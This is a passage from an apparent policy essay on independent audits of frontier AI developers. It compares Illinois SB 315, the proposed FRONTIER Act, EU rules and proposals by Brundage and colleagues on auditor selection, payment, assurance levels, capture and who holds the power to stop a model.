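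According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that he prefers uniform rules to a different set in each state. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never take place. The draft federal bill that Wiblin said Anthropic was circulating could have the same effect.

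In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to remain free to add stricter rules. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set the safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet that last request, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. But developers would still write the frameworks, and each IVO would propose its own methods for judging them.

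The table compares the main arrangements. The last column covers only the bill's rules for IVOs.

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | EU code and AI Act | EU platform audits | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer | Company | Company; Commission can appoint its own experts | Platform | Developer, among licensed IVOs |
| Payment | Developer | Not specified | Not specified | Platform; fee can't depend on result | Developer; funding rules to follow |
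| Dismissal | Developer can switch each year | Not specified | Not specified | Platform can switch; ten-year limit | No protection in the bill |
| Access | Statute sets requirements | Not specified | Enough to test the model properly | Data and premises | Everything reasonably necessary |
| Publication | Required, with redactions | Not specified | Summary where needed to manage risk | Required, without confidential parts | Required; Under Secretary reviews disputed redactions |
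| Later employment | Conflict screening | Not specified | Not specified | One-year limit on selling related services | Left to regulations |
| Who receives the report | Developer, then the public | Board committee | AI Office | Platform, regulators and the public | Under Secretary and developer together |
| Who checks the auditor | Competence rules only | Nobody named | Commission can run its own evaluation | No licensing body | Under Secretary licenses it and can order a repeat |
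| After a bad finding | Attorney general can seek penalties | Company is to fix it | Commission can fine, restrict or withdraw | Written plan within a month; Commission can fine | Written response; suspension if danger is imminent |

### Four levels of assurance

An audit based on a company's own documents deserves less confidence than one based on free access to its systems, but readers of a short summary may not know which kind it describes. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose labelling audits with one of four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels and less at the higher ones, where they also examine the whole organisation rather than mostly one system.

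"Frontier AI Auditing" proposes four levels of assurance for audits. It recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. It says the companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach level 2, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so no audit today can offer that assurance. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, for instance, depended on records that OpenAI supplied.

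A level describes how much an auditor could check, but it doesn't guarantee that the auditor reported everything it found. To encourage full reporting, Brundage and colleagues propose conflict-of-interest rules, such as cooling-off periods and disclosure of financial ties, and a non-profit to oversee the auditors. The non-profit would be modelled on the PCAOB, with standards that the government approves and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. KPMG obtained the PCAOB's inspection plans by hiring its staff, which suggests that such a body must guard its plans.

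They would also have each audit report state the conditions under which its findings hold. The findings would lapse once a condition stopped being met, such as when the company changed the model. This would make it harder for a company to keep advertising an old approval. The FRONTIER Act would similarly give an IVO seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid.

Besides legislation, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, and that insurers could ask for audits before covering a developer. Some customers would then have their own reason to want an honest auditor. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain work from such a system, but these authors also know its practical problems better than most.

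### Changing who chooses and pays

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits. The reform in Gujarat, where researchers assigned the auditors and paid them from a common pool, is one model. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a fee to cover their registration. Congress could set a similar fee to pay for audits, and the Under Secretary could assign an IVO to each company.

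As in Gujarat, pooled funding and assignment depend on each other. With pooled funding alone, an IVO would still need the developer's goodwill to win its next job. With assignment alone, a developer could refuse to pay for extra work after an awkward discovery. Even with both reforms, someone would have to punish a developer that delayed access.

A less drastic change would still let the developer choose the IVO for the first audit, but have the government assign a second IVO to repeat parts of it. The FRONTIER Act's power to order further assessments seems broad enough for this. The first IVO would know that another IVO, not chosen by the developer, might later examine the same records. Repeating the work would be most useful for checking facts, such as whether a safeguard was switched on, and less useful for judging whether overall benefits outweigh risks.

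### The power to stop a model

Even an honest auditor may be unable to stop a company from releasing a model the auditor considers dangerous. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. They define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop or constrain what follows in time to make a difference.

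Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record who made each important decision, who objected beforehand, and whether anyone could still reverse it. A supervisor outside the company would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The supervisor would eventually gain the power to stop work, first by contract and then by law. For now, they ask companies only to publish who inside and outside the company can say no, since one company can do that without waiting for its rivals. They treat a power to stop work as unproven until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation.

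The proposal would have the supervisor keep objectors' names from the public, to protect junior staff. But this wouldn't hide an employee from her boss, because she objects in front of the people making the decision. The proposal also says that her pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the decision going through, which would protect her better.

A supervisor that can stop a model is more useful, but developers also have more reason to corrupt it. As the no-bribe condition implies, a developer with more to lose can offer larger bribes, and blocking a frontier model could cost it far more than a fine. One safeguard is to divide the work, as the FRONTIER Act would by having an IVO report an imminent danger and the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to suspend the model. Even if a developer captured the Secretary, there would still be a written warning from the IVO, though confidentiality rules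 might keep it from the public.

### Too few auditors

The FRONTIER Act might require only a few dozen assessors. Apollo sent six people to OpenAI for four months. If each six-monthly assessment took that much work, five developers would need the equivalent of 20 full-time assessors, or 40 if a second team repeated every assessment. Assuming each assessor costs $1 million a year, 40 assessors split among the five developers would cost each one $8 million a year. That is about 0.25% of the $3.3 billion a year that a developer has to spend on AI before the IVO rules apply. The cost could be several times higher, since IVOs would also have to monitor companies between reports.

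Finding 40 people without ties to the industry could be harder. If the rules excluded anyone who had recently worked for a developer or owned shares in one, and that ruled out two-thirds of qualified people, the programme would need a pool of 120 to find 40. Brundage and colleagues propose easing the shortage with accreditation at several levels and teams drawn from more than one organisation. IVOs could also hire specialist subcontractors, who would have to meet the same conflict rules.

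Some of the laws allow for the shortage of auditors by delaying or waiving the requirement. Illinois gave auditors about a year and a half to prepare. The EU code excuses a company that can't find a qualified evaluator, which is risky because the company itself does the searching. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If no others qualified in that year, every large developer would have to use the same IVO. Developers couldn't choose a more lenient one, but the government could hardly revoke that IVO's licence without ending the programme.

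Public assignment needs the largest pool, because a draw among three firms soon becomes predictable. A regulator could draw individual assessors instead. If it drew teams of six from 40 people, each person would have a 15% chance of joining any one team, so neither the assessor nor the developer could count on meeting again. However, teams of strangers would need time to learn to work together.

### Leaks of secrets

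Assigning auditors at random would increase the risk that they carry secrets between competitors, because more people would see each company's systems. Pooled funding would not affect that risk.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers keep material on their own premises and restrict note-taking during the yearly compliance audits. This protects secrets, but an auditor without copies may be unable to prove later what she saw, and a second auditor can't tell whether the company has since altered the records. The bill would require any security limits on IVOs to be narrow, and both the IVO and the developer would have to keep the supporting material for five years, which should make later checks easier. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site, or having AI software summarise it. AI agents made mistakes in METR's inquiry at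 OpenAI, so such summaries would need some independent check.

Secrecy does less harm when someone other than the company can decide what counts as a secret, and the FRONTIER Act goes further in this respect than current contracts for embedded evaluators. But the Act also exempts IVO reports held by the government from freedom of information requests, so if the Under Secretary sided with the developer, a journalist couldn't obtain the hidden parts that way.

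### Captured officials

Moving power from companies to the government helps only if officials use it honestly. The federal government already reviews some frontier models before release, under a voluntary framework that it has kept confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. Unless outsiders know what the reviewers are supposed to check, they can't judge whether the reviewers are lenient.

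The FRONTIER Act would concentrate a good deal of power in the Commerce Department. An Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary would license IVOs and rule on redactions. Assessments couldn't begin until the first licence was issued, so the Under Secretary could delay them by issuing none. The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the spending, revenue and computing thresholds that determine which companies the rules cover. The bill says the thresholds should track real danger, but an official could still raise them to exempt a favoured company. If cheaper models were found to have become dangerous, covering them would require a new law.

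The bill has some protection against this. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. State attorneys general could receive reports and sue developers. But a state couldn't start its own case over the same violations while a federal one was under way, so a federal attorney general friendly to the developer could sue first and settle for a small sum.

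The European Commission has even more power over a model, since it can investigate and fine the developer and have the model withdrawn from the market. Member states and developers' home governments can also put pressure on the Commission. Rules that have a public body assign auditors can be reversed, too. In Italy, mayors regained part of their power to appoint auditors after eight years.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare a good stop rule to a rocket launch, where any one station can halt the countdown. Giving several regulators this power would make capture much harder. If three bodies could each stop a model and each had a 20% chance of being captured, the chance that all three were captured would be under 1%, as long as the same pressure didn't reach them all. But the rule would also cause more mistaken stops. If each body wrongly blocked 5% of safe models, about 14% would face at least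 one block, and developers would press politicians to abolish the rule. A compromise would be to let any one body delay a model for a few weeks and require two to stop it for longer.
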